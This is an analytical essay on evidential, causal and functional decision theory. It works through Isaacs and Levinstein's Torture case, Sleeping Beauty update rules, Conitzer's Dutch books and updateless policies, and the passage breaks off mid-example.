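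U(pay) = −tL − 1 − d

U(refuse) = −tL − c.

Rigging the light can only lead to more offers, so d is never less than c, and refusing is better by at least $1. The value of t depends on what the agent expects itself to do. It is 0.9 if the agent is sure it will refuse and 0.867 if it is sure it will pay. But the agent uses the same t for both acts, so this does not affect which one is better.

A functional agent counts more of the consequences, because the same procedure with the same input produces the decision in both rounds. If the procedure returns "pay", the agent pays in both rounds of a red-red sequence, so it counts both dollars, as an evidential agent does. It also treats the colour of a rigged light as depending on the procedure's output. But the coin does not depend on that output, so the agent assigns the same probability to tails either way and refuses to pay.

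Unlike the agent in Optional Newcomb, John isn't paying to prevent a bad choice later. He "buys himself nothing," as Isaacs and Levinstein put it, because his only later decision is whether to pay again, and paying now doesn't improve that decision.

### Paying for false alarms

Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a person who has rare but very painful migraines. A biotech company can predict them and sends a warning the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send warnings at random when no migraine is coming, so that each warning is less worrying. Paying for this would be foolish because it doesn't prevent migraines.

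Suppose the person has a migraine on 2 days in every 100 and the company always warns of it. Under the basic service, a warning means a migraine is certain. If the extra service adds two false warnings in every 100 days, a warning means only a 50 per cent chance of a migraine. The person gets twice as many warnings, each indicating half the chance of a migraine, and has the same number of migraines.

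The comparison shows how John's payment dilutes the bad news, but not why EDT recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that EDT would not recommend the extra service. A person deciding whether to buy it expects 2 migraines in every 100 days either way, so buying it is not good news.

To make the cases match, suppose that a warning has already arrived and the person cannot remember whether they bought the extra service. The company now calls to offer it, and the person knows that they always give the same answer to this call. If they accept, they probably accepted before, so the chance of a migraine is only 50 per cent. If they decline, a migraine is certain. EDT therefore recommends buying the service, even though the purchase cannot affect the warning. It does so only because of the added forgetfulness and self-prediction, so a critic of EDT cannot rely on the foolishness of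 the original purchase alone.

### Is John entitled to be so sure of himself?

EDT recommends paying only because John takes his present decision as evidence of his decision in another round. He has the same desires and evidence each time he sees red, and he remembers nothing that could make him decide differently. These facts weaken an objection that an evidential theorist might raise, that no one could be so certain of their own consistency.

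Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, defends a stronger assumption in a related case. An agent wakes twice without remembering the first time, and the room may be white on one occasion and black on the other. Conitzer argues that if she accepts a bet in the white room, this is strong evidence that she would accept it in the black one. Similarly, someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left will expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless they have reason to think the side matters. John's case needs only a weaker assumption, because he cannot tell one red light from the other.

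Theorists who study games in which players forget earlier moves make the same assumption. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium for such a player. In the causal kind, the player considers changing its action at one moment while holding fixed what it does at every other moment. In the evidential kind, it assumes that any change also applies at every moment it cannot distinguish from that one.

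We could still add details that remove the connection between the agent's decisions in the two rooms. Conitzer imagines a brain scan showing that separate parts of her brain make decisions in white rooms and in black rooms. He replies that a case against EDT needs to work under only one possible description. We could equally suppose the scan shows that the colour of the room does not influence her decisions.

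Isaacs and Levinstein say that Torture works even if John is less than certain of his consistency. Suppose that, whichever decision he makes now, he is 99 per cent confident that he would make the same one in the other round. With equal weight on each red flash, his credence in torture is 0.867 if he pays and just under 0.9 if he refuses, so under EDT he pays once L exceeds about $59. At 75 per cent confidence, the credences are about 0.875 and 0.891, and he pays once L exceeds about $90. The effect disappears only at 50 per cent, when his present decision gives him no evidence about the other.

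### Would knowing his motives help?

Isaacs and Levinstein think the tickle defence, which relies on an agent's knowledge of its own motives, clearly fails in Torture because John's decision itself matters, not any feeling that comes before it.

Their claim follows from John's certainty. Let T be a full description of his beliefs and desires, and suppose that he saw red in an earlier round. For T to make his present act uninformative, we would need

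Pr(he paid earlier | T and he pays now) = Pr(he paid earlier | T and he refuses now).

If John is certain that he always decides the same way, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. No description of his motives can make the two sides equal while leaving both acts open.

The tickle defence is stronger if John is only nearly certain. It was designed for common causes like his motives, which influence what he does in both rounds. Suppose his motives make him refuse 99 per cent of the time, and his rare payments are independent lapses. His decisions in two rounds would then match about 98 per cent of the time. But if he knew his motives, paying now would give him no evidence about what he did in an earlier round, and EDT would recommend keeping his dollar. So John's confidence that he is consistent is not enough for EDT to recommend paying. He must also expect his decisions to match when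 he does something that his motives made unlikely.

Isaacs and Levinstein can ensure this by describing John's mind in more detail. Suppose his brain is deterministic and erasing his memory returns it to exactly its earlier state. Anything that leads him to pay in one round would then lead him to pay in the other, including factors he could never notice by examining his motives.

Huttegger would say that such an agent does not act with "integrity", meaning that its choice does not depend only on its credences, its utilities and the decision rule it accepts. An agent with hidden influences on its choices treats itself partly as an observer would. Huttegger thinks that this compromises the agent's evaluation of its acts, though he does not consider it irrational. An evidential theorist could therefore argue that we can learn little from Torture about agents who are fully in charge of what they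 do.

Huttegger reports that Lewis had already objected to this way of protecting EDT. Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also guide agents who are only partly rational. For example, John might not know how much he fears torture until he finds himself reaching for his wallet. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the theories, since any theory will give poor advice to someone who cannot supply the beliefs and desires it needs.

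Frank Ramsey suggested a broader defence, quoted by Huttegger, that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". Other people can treat a choice as evidence about the past, and so can the agent afterwards, but not while choosing. If Ramsey is right, John cannot use his decision as evidence that he paid in round 1, so under EDT he refuses. But this view also removes the evidential case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's forecast is in the past too. The view is also odd in John's case, since he knows that as soon as he decides, his decision will look like evidence that he paid earlier.

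### Deciding to pay and then keeping the dollar

Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement does better. John is certain that he always decides the same way on seeing red, but he could still decide to pay and then fail to hand over the money. Suppose such slips are very rare and independent across the two rounds.

If John has decided to pay, he decides to pay whenever he sees red, so the probability of torture is about 0.867. Keeping the dollar by accident would not raise that probability, because an accident is no evidence about the other round. He would do better to keep the dollar, so paying is not ratifiable. If he has decided to refuse, the probability of torture is 0.9 whether or not he pays by accident, so refusing still looks better and is ratifiable.

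Isaacs and Levinstein grant that a ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's verdict. They say their target is classic EDT, and they are sceptical of ratifiability requirements because these sometimes rule out every act. But in Torture, the requirement leaves John with exactly one act, the one they recommend.

An evidential theorist who adopts the requirement can refuse to pay in Torture and still take one box in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor foresees slips as well as decisions. The refusal also depends on John's slips in the two rounds being unrelated. If he were certain that his actions in the two rounds always match, even when he slips, keeping the dollar now would mean he had also kept it before. The probability of torture would then be 0.867 if he paid and 0.9 if he did not, whatever he had decided, so paying would be the only ratifiable act.

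### Twins instead of forgetting

Some philosophers regard memory loss as a failure of rationality, and might blame it for John's trouble. Isaacs and Levinstein offer them a version in which John has a twin and both are sure that they will make the same choice. For example, suppose the captors toss one coin to decide the fate of both twins and another to decide which twin sees the first light. They tell neither twin the order. The twin who goes first can pay to make the other twin's light red.

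Each twin sees only one light and forgets nothing. From the start, he gives equal probability to going first and going second. After he sees red, the probability of torture is again about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he refuses. Calculating these probabilities requires no disputed rule about how to weigh different moments. If he counts only his own dollar, EDT recommends paying when torture is worse than losing about $30.

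Conitzer makes a similar change to his own case, replacing the forgetful agent with two people in separate rooms who cannot communicate and who bet from a shared account. If they are psychological twins who follow EDT, they still lose money. He warns that a loss by a pair is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one person, since rational players in a prisoner's dilemma can end up with a result that both dislike. This worry is smaller for his two bettors because, unlike the players in that dilemma, they want the same thing. It is smaller still for John and his twin, because each spends a dollar of his own and gets nothing for it.

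Some people who sympathize with EDT think that an agent controls what its exact copy does. The online essay *Can you control the past* describes an agent whose copy is far away, each with a whiteboard. The agent can make words appear on the copy's board by writing them on its own, because the copy will write the same thing. In the same sense, John may control whether his twin pays, and through that the colour of a light. But he wants the coin to have landed heads, and that doesn't depend on what either twin does.

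## Does the result depend on how the agent reasons about where it is in time?

John's credence in torture is 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he refuses. These numbers come from giving every red flash equal weight, which is one rule for self-locating belief, or belief about who, where or when one is. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that their argument fails under one well-known alternative, because paying would no longer lower John's credence in torture.

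### Sleeping Beauty

The standard test for such rules is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to most philosophers in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

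Halfers answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Elga also argued for 1/3 without imagining repetitions. If the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday look the same to Beauty, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. This makes heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday equally likely, so each has probability 1/3.

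David Lewis defended 1/2 in reply. He gave heads on Monday a probability of 1/2 and each of the two tails wakings 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. This is awkward because the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Some later philosophers, known as double halfers, keep the probability of heads at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday.

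### Three rules for updating

The online essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* sets out three general rules. Each multiplies the prior probability of each possible world W by a factor, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Let n(W) be the number of moments in W at which someone observes anything, and let n_E(W) be the number at which someone has the evidence E. The rules weight each world as follows.

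Self-indication: Pr(W) × n_E(W)

Self-sampling: Pr(W) × n_E(W) / n(W)

Minimal rule: Pr(W) if n_E(W) is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Self-indication favours worlds where the evidence occurs more often, while self-sampling favours those where it makes up a larger share of all observations. The minimal rule only excludes worlds where nobody ever has the evidence. If we count only Beauty's wakings as observations, the rules give these credences in heads.

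| Rule | When Beauty wakes | After she learns it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Minimal rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Meacham (2008) defended the minimal rule in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, calling it "compartmentalized conditionalization". The agent first decides how likely each world is, then divides that probability among the moments in that world that might be the present one. Meacham imagines an agent who thinks worlds A and B are equally likely, and who might be at either of two moments in each. She then learns that she is not at one of the moments in A. Under the minimal rule, her credence in A stays at 1/2, because A is still possible. If she instead spreads her credence evenly over the three remaining moments, her credence in A falls to 1/3.

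Compartmentalized conditionalization is the most common form of what Michael Titelbaum calls the relevance-limiting thesis. Under this thesis, only evidence about what the world is like should change an agent's beliefs about what the world is like. So when John sees a red light, all he learns about the world is that he sees red at least once.

### Torture under the minimal rule

The effect on John's case is easiest to see with 1,000 prisoners who never pay and 1,000 who always do. The coin again lands tails for half of each group.

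| Lights in rounds 1 and 2 | Non-payers, tails | Non-payers, heads | Payers, tails | Payers, heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 405 | 5 | 450 | 50 |
| Red, green | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, red | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Green, green | 5 | 405 | 5 | 405 |
| Red at least once | 495 | 95 | 495 | 95 |

Rigging the light turns red-green sequences into red-red ones, so it doesn't change whether a prisoner sees red at least once. In each group, 590 prisoners see red at least once, and 495 of them face torture. Under the minimal rule, the probability of torture is therefore 0.495 / 0.59, or about 0.839, whether John pays or refuses. Paying costs a dollar without lowering this probability, so EDT recommends refusing.

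The minimal rule does this by changing what John should believe if he refuses. He can no longer treat the red light as an ordinary signal with 90 per cent accuracy. If he sees red in both rounds, torture is nearly certain, because 405 of the 410 non-payers who see red twice had tails. If he sees red only once, the two lights cancel out and the probability is 0.5. The minimal rule counts a prisoner who sees red twice only once, so the average probability of torture after seeing red is below 0.9.

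Self-sampling gives the same 0.867 and 0.9 as self-indication, because every prisoner sees exactly two lights and so n(W) is the same in every world. Switching to self-sampling therefore doesn't help John's critics or his defenders. The two rules disagree about Beauty because the coin determines how many times she wakes. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that John's uncertainty about which round he is in is no more mysterious than not being sure what time it is.

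They also say that most philosophers who work on these questions reject the relevance-limiting thesis, and give an example of why. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with two green flashes and a red one, and each red flash with one green flash and two red ones. If John sees a red flash and can't keep track of the others, the flash seems to be evidence of tails. But he was certain to see both colours at some point however the coin landed, so under the relevance-limiting thesis the flashes give him no evidence about the coin.

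Meacham grants that his account has counterintuitive consequences, but he thinks they are less bad than those of Elga's account and no worse than those of Lewis's. He values the minimal rule partly because it keeps beliefs steady over time. Someone watching an accurate clock constantly replaces her beliefs about the time, and this alone shouldn't change her mind about anything else.

### Why an evidential agent might want the minimal rule

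Betting gives an evidential theorist another reason to like the minimal rule. Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers, a set of bets that are each acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking, she can take another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer thinks each bet is fair, so a tiny bonus would make her accept it. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10, and if it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall either way.

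Frank Arntzenius had already seen why such a scheme fails against a halfer who follows EDT. The halfer reasons that if she accepts the bet now and the coin landed tails, she also accepts it on the other day. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so she declines. Only a halfer who follows CDT loses the money, because she values each bet on its own.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, turns this into a general result. Let N_W be the number of times Beauty wakes in world W, and let X_W be what she gains there from a single bet. Two very different agents accept the bets offered at her wakings exactly when

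Σ_W Pr(W) × N_W × X_W > 0,

where Pr(W) is the probability of W before she wakes. A thirder who follows CDT has N_W in her credences, because she gives more weight to worlds with more wakings. A halfer who follows EDT has it in her payoffs, because she expects to make the same bet at every waking. Briggs proves that neither is open to a Dutch book, provided that Beauty has the same evidence whenever she wakes. A thirder who follows EDT counts the wakings twice, and Briggs has a separate Dutch book against her. On this view, evidential theorists should be halfers, and causal theorists should be thirders.

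The halfer rule that Briggs has in mind is the minimal rule. An evidential agent who uses this rule already refuses to pay in the original version of Torture, and can say that Isaacs and Levinstein have refuted only the combination of EDT with the wrong updating rule.

But a person's view about how to make decisions seems a poor reason to believe anything about a coin. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects that someone torn between EDT and CDT would have to adjust her credence in heads according to how seriously she takes each theory, and calls this "bizarrely ad hoc".

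Betting results are also hard to interpret. *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (Abramowitz, 2025) uses a betting argument to support a credence of 1/3 in heads. Beauty stakes a fraction of her wealth at even odds, on Sunday and at each waking, and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many repetitions. She does best by staking nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails whenever she wakes. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, an agent who gives tails a probability p should stake a fraction p − (1 − p) of her wealth at even odds, so a stake of one third implies that p is 2/3.

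But a halfer who follows EDT would stake the same amount. If she stakes a fraction b of her wealth on each bet, she expects to end up with 1 − b times her wealth after heads and (1 + b)² times her wealth after tails, since she expects to stake b both times. If she gives heads and tails equal probability and maximizes expected log wealth, as the Kelly criterion does, the best value of b is again one third, so her stake doesn't reveal which credence she has. Abramowitz also proves that halfers remain open to a Dutch book, but the halfer in that proof evaluates each bet separately, as a causal agent would.

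Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, warns that agents can act strangely in these games for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. He shows that in additive games, where the payoffs from separate choices add up, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her ex ante expected payout (calculated before the experiment begins), while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. He doesn't think this necessarily settles the matter, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) still defends 1/2 against Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty to use.

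### Bright and dim lights

Isaacs and Levinstein don't want their case to depend on this dispute, so they change the lights. The captors toss a second fair coin. If it lands heads, the light is bright in round 1 and dim in round 2, and if tails, the order is reversed. Each prisoner now sees one bright light and one dim one, so he never has the same experience twice.

Suppose that John sees a dim red light and that he pays whenever he sees red, whether the light is dim or bright. If the first coin landed tails and the dim light comes first, it is red with probability 0.9. If the dim light comes second, there are two ways for it to be red. The bright light may have been red, in which case John rigged the dim one, and this has probability 0.9. Or the bright light may have been green and the dim one red anyway, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total is 0.99. The same reasoning for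 heads gives 0.1 if the dim light comes first and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if it comes second. Therefore

Pr(tails and dim red) = ½ × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.99) = 0.4725

Pr(heads and dim red) = ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.19) = 0.0725

Pr(tails | dim red) = 0.4725 / 0.545 ≈ 0.867.

If John never pays, nobody rigs the dim light. The light is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, so the probability of torture is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. The published derivation has misprints in some of the labels for the second coin, but its figures are correct.

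All three update rules now agree. A dim red light appears at most once, so n_E(W) is never more than 1, and the number of times John has the evidence no longer matters. Under EDT, he pays even if he accepts the minimal rule.

The trick comes from Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", in which Beauty sees red paper on one day and blue paper on the other, with a second coin deciding the order. If Beauty sees red paper, three equally likely worlds remain. In one, the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper is red. In the other two, it landed tails, and red comes first or second. The minimal rule therefore gives heads a probability of 1/3, although the colour of the paper has nothing to do with the first coin. Similarly, if John refuses to pay, the minimal rule gives torture a probability of 0.839 when he notices only that the light is red, and 0.9 once he also notices that it is dim. The probability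 would also have been 0.9 if he had noticed that the light was bright.

Briggs counts this instability against halfers. Conitzer reports Pittard's suggestion that halfers should find a version of their view that keeps the answer at 1/2 in Technicolor Beauty. One candidate works like self-sampling, so it wouldn't protect John, who has two lights however the coin lands.

### Paying on only one kind of red

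Isaacs and Levinstein mention that, with two kinds of red light, John could adopt policies such as paying when the light is dim but not when it is bright. They say, without giving the calculations, that he will prefer paying on any red light to these more complicated policies. Calculating the values from their set-up gives a different ranking. The figures below assume John has just seen dim red, and the last column includes his expected payments in both rounds.

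| Policy | Probability of torture | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 0.9 | $0 |
| Pay on any red | 0.867 | $1.92 |
| Pay only on bright red | 0.867 | $0.83 |
| Pay only on dim red | 0.9 | $1.00 |

Only an earlier payment on a bright light can rig a dim one, so whether John pays on dim red doesn't affect how informative a dim red light is. Paying only on bright red lowers the probability of torture as much as paying on any red does, and it saves him more than a dollar. If torture is worse than losing about $25, John would most like to learn that his policy is to pay only on bright red.

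But someone with that policy refuses to pay when the light is dim. If the light had been bright, the best news about John's policy would have been that he pays only on dim red, so he would again have refused.

This alone doesn't rescue EDT. John is deciding whether to hand over a dollar now, not choosing a policy for both kinds of light. EDT recommends paying if that is strong enough evidence that he also pays on bright red. If he is certain that he treats both alike, the relevant probabilities are 0.867 and 0.9, and he pays once torture is worse than losing about $58, as in the original case. If his choice on dim red is no evidence about his choice on bright red, paying has no news value and he refuses.

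Between these extremes, John's choice is weaker evidence about torture. Suppose that, before any light flashes, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his choice on bright red would match his choice on dim red, whether he pays or refuses on dim red. On seeing dim red, his credence in torture is then about 0.880 if he pays and 0.886 if he refuses. He pays only if torture is worse than losing about $185.

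EDT recommends paying if John is certain that he would choose the same way with either kind of light, because the mixed policies are then impossible. Otherwise, Isaacs and Levinstein's claim about mixed policies is false, and the recommendation depends on how strongly his choice with one kind of light indicates his choice with the other. Using brighter and dimmer lights avoids relying on a disputed rule about self-locating belief, but it adds the assumption that an agent's choice given one piece of evidence indicates what the agent would do given another.

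### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer makes the same assumption in his Dutch book against EDT. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and, as before, doesn't remember Monday when she wakes on Tuesday. One coin, with a white side and a black side, determines the colour of Monday's room. A second coin determines the colour of Tuesday's room. If it lands "grey", the room is grey. If it lands "opposite", the room is black after a white Monday and white after a black one.

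A bookmaker offers Beauty two kinds of bet. Bet 1 is available once, before the experiment. It costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands grey, so she gains 22 or loses 20. Bet 2 is available whenever she wakes in a white or black room. It costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands opposite, so she gains 9 or loses 24.

| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
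| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Bet 2 on Tuesday | not offered | +9 | +9 | not offered |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The four columns are equally likely, and an agent that accepts every bet loses 2 in each of them. CDT and EDT both recommend bet 1, which has an expected gain of 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1, but they differ on bet 2.

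Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This excludes only the last column. In each of the other three, exactly one of her two wakings is in a white room, so all three update rules give each column a probability of 1/3. A causal agent counts only the present bet, which is worth

(2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2,

and declines. An evidential agent takes her acceptance as a sign that she also accepts in the black room. In the two columns marked "opposite", she therefore expects to gain 18. Accepting is worth

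(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4,

and declining is worth 0, so she accepts. The black room is no different, so she accepts there too and is certain to lose.

Conitzer explains the mistake as a biased sample. When Beauty sees white, she counts what she would win by accepting in the black room if the second coin landed opposite. Accepting in the black room loses her money only in the last column, which she has just ruled out, so she counts the winning bets in that room but not the losing one.

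He doesn't think her problem is a lack of information, because the bookmaker could go to sleep and wake with her under the same conditions, and so know no more than she does. Even if she learned the bookmaker's entire betting plan in advance, EDT would still recommend each bet when he offered it.

Being a halfer does not protect her either. The proof that halfers who follow EDT are safe assumes that Beauty has the same evidence every time she wakes. In Conitzer's analysis, such a halfer makes two errors that normally cancel out. She gives too little probability to worlds in which she has her present evidence several times, and she counts the effects of her act several times in those worlds. In the white room, she doesn't make the first error, because she has that evidence at most once, but she still counts the bet in the black room, so the second error is not cancelled.

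The case requires a substantial connection between the two choices. Let x be the probability that she accepts in the black room given that she accepts in the white one, and y the probability that she accepts there given that she declines in the white one. On her evidence in the white room,

V(accept) = (2/3) × (9 + 9x) − (1/3) × 24 = 6x − 2

V(decline) = (2/3) × 9y = 6y.

She accepts only if x exceeds y by more than 1/3. If she thinks her other choices are equally likely to match her current one whether or not she accepts, the probability of a match must be above 2/3. John needs a much weaker connection, since any positive one between his choices on dim and bright red will make him pay if he fears torture enough.

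### When is one choice evidence about another?

The argument for a connection is strongest when an agent has exactly the same evidence on both occasions. Briggs argues that an agent who cannot tell two moments apart must have the same beliefs and desires at each, since otherwise she could use the difference to tell them apart. If she also uses the same decision procedure, and her beliefs, desires and decision procedure determine what she does, she must make the same choice both times. This argument covers John's two red lights in the original case, but not a dim light and a bright one, because he can tell those apart.

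To extend it, we have to assume that the difference doesn't influence the choice, as Conitzer does for his white and black rooms. This is easy to accept for a person who hardly notices how bright a light is, but less obvious for an agent like John, who might have calculated that the ideal policy treats the two kinds of light differently.

It is also not enough for Beauty to expect her choices to match, just as it was not enough for John. If she thinks she could accept bet 2 only through a momentary lapse, then even supposing she accepts in the white room, she will expect to decline in the black one, so EDT recommends declining. The symmetry of the rooms doesn't rule this out.

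Some game theorists use definitions that limit the connection between a player's choices in different situations. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* uses an evidential equilibrium of this kind. When a player considers changing her action at moments she cannot tell apart, she holds fixed what she does in all other situations. An agent who reasoned this way would decline bet 2. She would also refuse to pay on dim red, because she would treat her conduct on bright red as settled. Conitzer finds the restriction "highly unappealing" as a view about evidence. Under it, Beauty learns nothing from her choice in the white room about what she does in the black one, even if she knows that the colour does not affect how she decides.

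A connection can also be too weak for the minimal rule to work as intended, as *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* illustrates with this case. God tosses a fair coin. On heads, he gives a red jacket to one of ten people, chosen at random, and on tails he gives one to all ten. He then offers everyone in a red jacket the same bet. If the bet wins $6 on heads and loses $1 on tails, then before the toss, the expected value of planning to accept is 0.5 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.20 per person, so the plan is bad.

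Under the minimal rule, a person who sees that she has a red jacket keeps her credence in heads at 1/2, since someone gets a red jacket either way. If she cares equally about everyone's money and is certain that the others choose as she does, accepting is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −$2, so she declines. But unconscious differences between people might make her choice weaker evidence about theirs. If her accepting raises the probability that each of the others accepts by less than 5/9, EDT recommends accepting. An evidential agent who follows the minimal rule therefore sticks to her earlier plan only if her choice is strong enough evidence about people who share her evidence. The rule still fails in Conitzer's bets if her choice is also strong evidence about situations in which she would have different evidence.

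Conitzer suggests one more way to defend EDT. His bets work against an agent who treats her choice as evidence about similar choices, made by herself or by someone like her, but not against one who treats it as evidence about a lesion or a demon's forecast. An evidential theorist might therefore ignore evidence about similar choices and keep the other kind, although Conitzer isn't sure that anyone could do this coherently. Such an agent would refuse to pay in Torture and could still take one box in Newcomb's problem. She would also have to defect against her psychological twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because her only reason to cooperate is what her choice indicates about the twin's. A predictor who forecasts by running a copy of the agent is hard to classify, since the forecast is a fact about the world that depends on a choice very like her own.

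## Would choosing a policy before the evidence arrives remove the problem?

Before any light flashes, John would rather not be someone who pays. He changes his mind only because he sees red, just as the homeowner in XOR Blackmail changes hers only because she receives a letter. A theory could prevent this by making the agent stick to its earlier judgement.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes updateful from updateless EDT. An updateful agent follows ordinary EDT and chooses the act with the highest expected utility given everything it now knows. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do given each piece of evidence it might receive. It picks the policy that is best ex ante, judged by the probabilities it held before any of that evidence arrived, and follows it whatever it learns.

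In Torture, the coin lands tails half the time whatever John's policy is, so paying only adds to his costs. An updateless John therefore refuses, however much he fears torture, and making the lights bright and dim doesn't change this. In XOR Blackmail, the expected loss before any letter arrives is higher for payers than for refusers, so an updateless homeowner refuses too.

The policy view works in these cases because the red light depends on both the coin and John's policy. Before he sees anything, his policy is no evidence about the coin. Once he has seen red, a policy that produces many red lights partly explains the light, which makes tails less likely. The letter likewise depends on both the termites and what the homeowner would do.

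Updateless EDT still counts any correlation that was there from the start. Suppose the smoking lesion works only by causing an urge. Planning to smoke if one feels the urge is then not evidence of the lesion, and an agent who enjoys smoking will adopt that plan. But suppose the lesion also weakens willpower, so that 90 per cent of people with the lesion have this plan, compared with 50 per cent of the others. If 200 people in 1,000 have the lesion, they include 180 of the 580 people with the plan (31 per cent) and 20 of the 420 people without the plan (about 5 per cent). With the earlier utilities for smoking and cancer, updateless EDT recommends a policy of abstaining, which does nothing to prevent cancer. Choosing a policy in advance therefore doesn't stop an agent from managing the news when the policy is a symptom.

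### The calculator bet

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason for an evidential agent not to update. In his example, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes, an agent is initially 50 per cent confident of a mathematical statement X. It has a calculator that randomly gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, and the calculator outputs that X is true. Christiano thinks it is clear that the agent should now bet as if it were 99 per cent confident.

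But suppose the universe is so large that N copies of the agent face the same choice, each with its own calculator. The agent is certain that every copy who sees "true" will choose as it does, and it cares about the copies' total winnings. Someone offers each copy a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. A single agent who is 99 per cent confident that X is true would expect to lose $9.01 on this bet (0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01).

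An evidential agent also counts the bets its copies make. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and win. If X is false, only 0.01N copies see "true" and lose. Hence

V(accept) = 0.99 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 = 0.8801N,

and the agent accepts. It would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99.99 per cent.

The calculator's reliability enters this sum twice, once in the probability of X and again in the number of copies who place the bet. An updateless agent uses the original probability of 0.5, so it counts the reliability only once:

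V(accept when it says "true") = 0.5 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1,000 = −4.505N.

It declines, and would risk at most $99 to win $1, as a person with 99 per cent confidence should.

Unlike in Sleeping Beauty, the number of observers here is the same whether or not X is true, so self-indication and self-sampling both give X a probability of 0.99. The minimal rule leaves it at 0.5, because some of the N copies will see "true" either way. An evidential agent that uses the minimal rule therefore bets at the right odds, but it has to say that it learned nothing about X from the calculator.

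Christiano accepts something close to this. He thinks EDT's formula already accounts for the evidence, since more copies see "true" if X is true. On his view, "updating" just describes this part of the calculation, so an evidential agent should not first update and then put the resulting belief into the formula.

The double counting also depends on which copies the agent thinks will choose as it does. Suppose copies who see "false" can bet against X on the same terms, and they also choose as the agent does. If they all bet, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, whether or not X is true. The total is −$9.01N either way, so the agent declines even if it has updated.

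### Why functional agents have this problem too

The agent with the calculator isn't managing the news, because it gives X the same probability whether it accepts or declines the bet. Its mistake is to multiply an updated probability by the winnings of a group whose size depends on the same evidence. When John pays, by contrast, the probability of torture falls, and he cares only about what happens to him.

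FDT protects an agent from John's mistake but not from double counting. A functional agent asks what would follow if its procedure returned "accept" on seeing "true", in which case every copy who sees "true" would place the bet. If the agent has already raised its confidence in X to 0.99, it calculates the same total as the evidential agent, 0.8801N, and accepts. A causal agent can safely update because it counts only its own bet. FDT therefore also needs to evaluate its outputs using the probabilities it had before the evidence arrived, although it refuses to pay in Torture even without this step.

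### Copying oneself after a win

Judging a whole policy doesn't help if the agent uses the wrong probabilities. Suppose an agent has $10 for charity. It can donate the money now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100, all of which it would donate. The ticket is worth $1 on average, so the agent should donate the $10.

The agent can also make copies of itself in exactly its present state of mind, as it decides which policy to adopt. It considers a policy called "buy and copy", under which it buys a ticket and, if it wins, donates the $100 and makes 1,000 copies. If it loses, it makes no copies.

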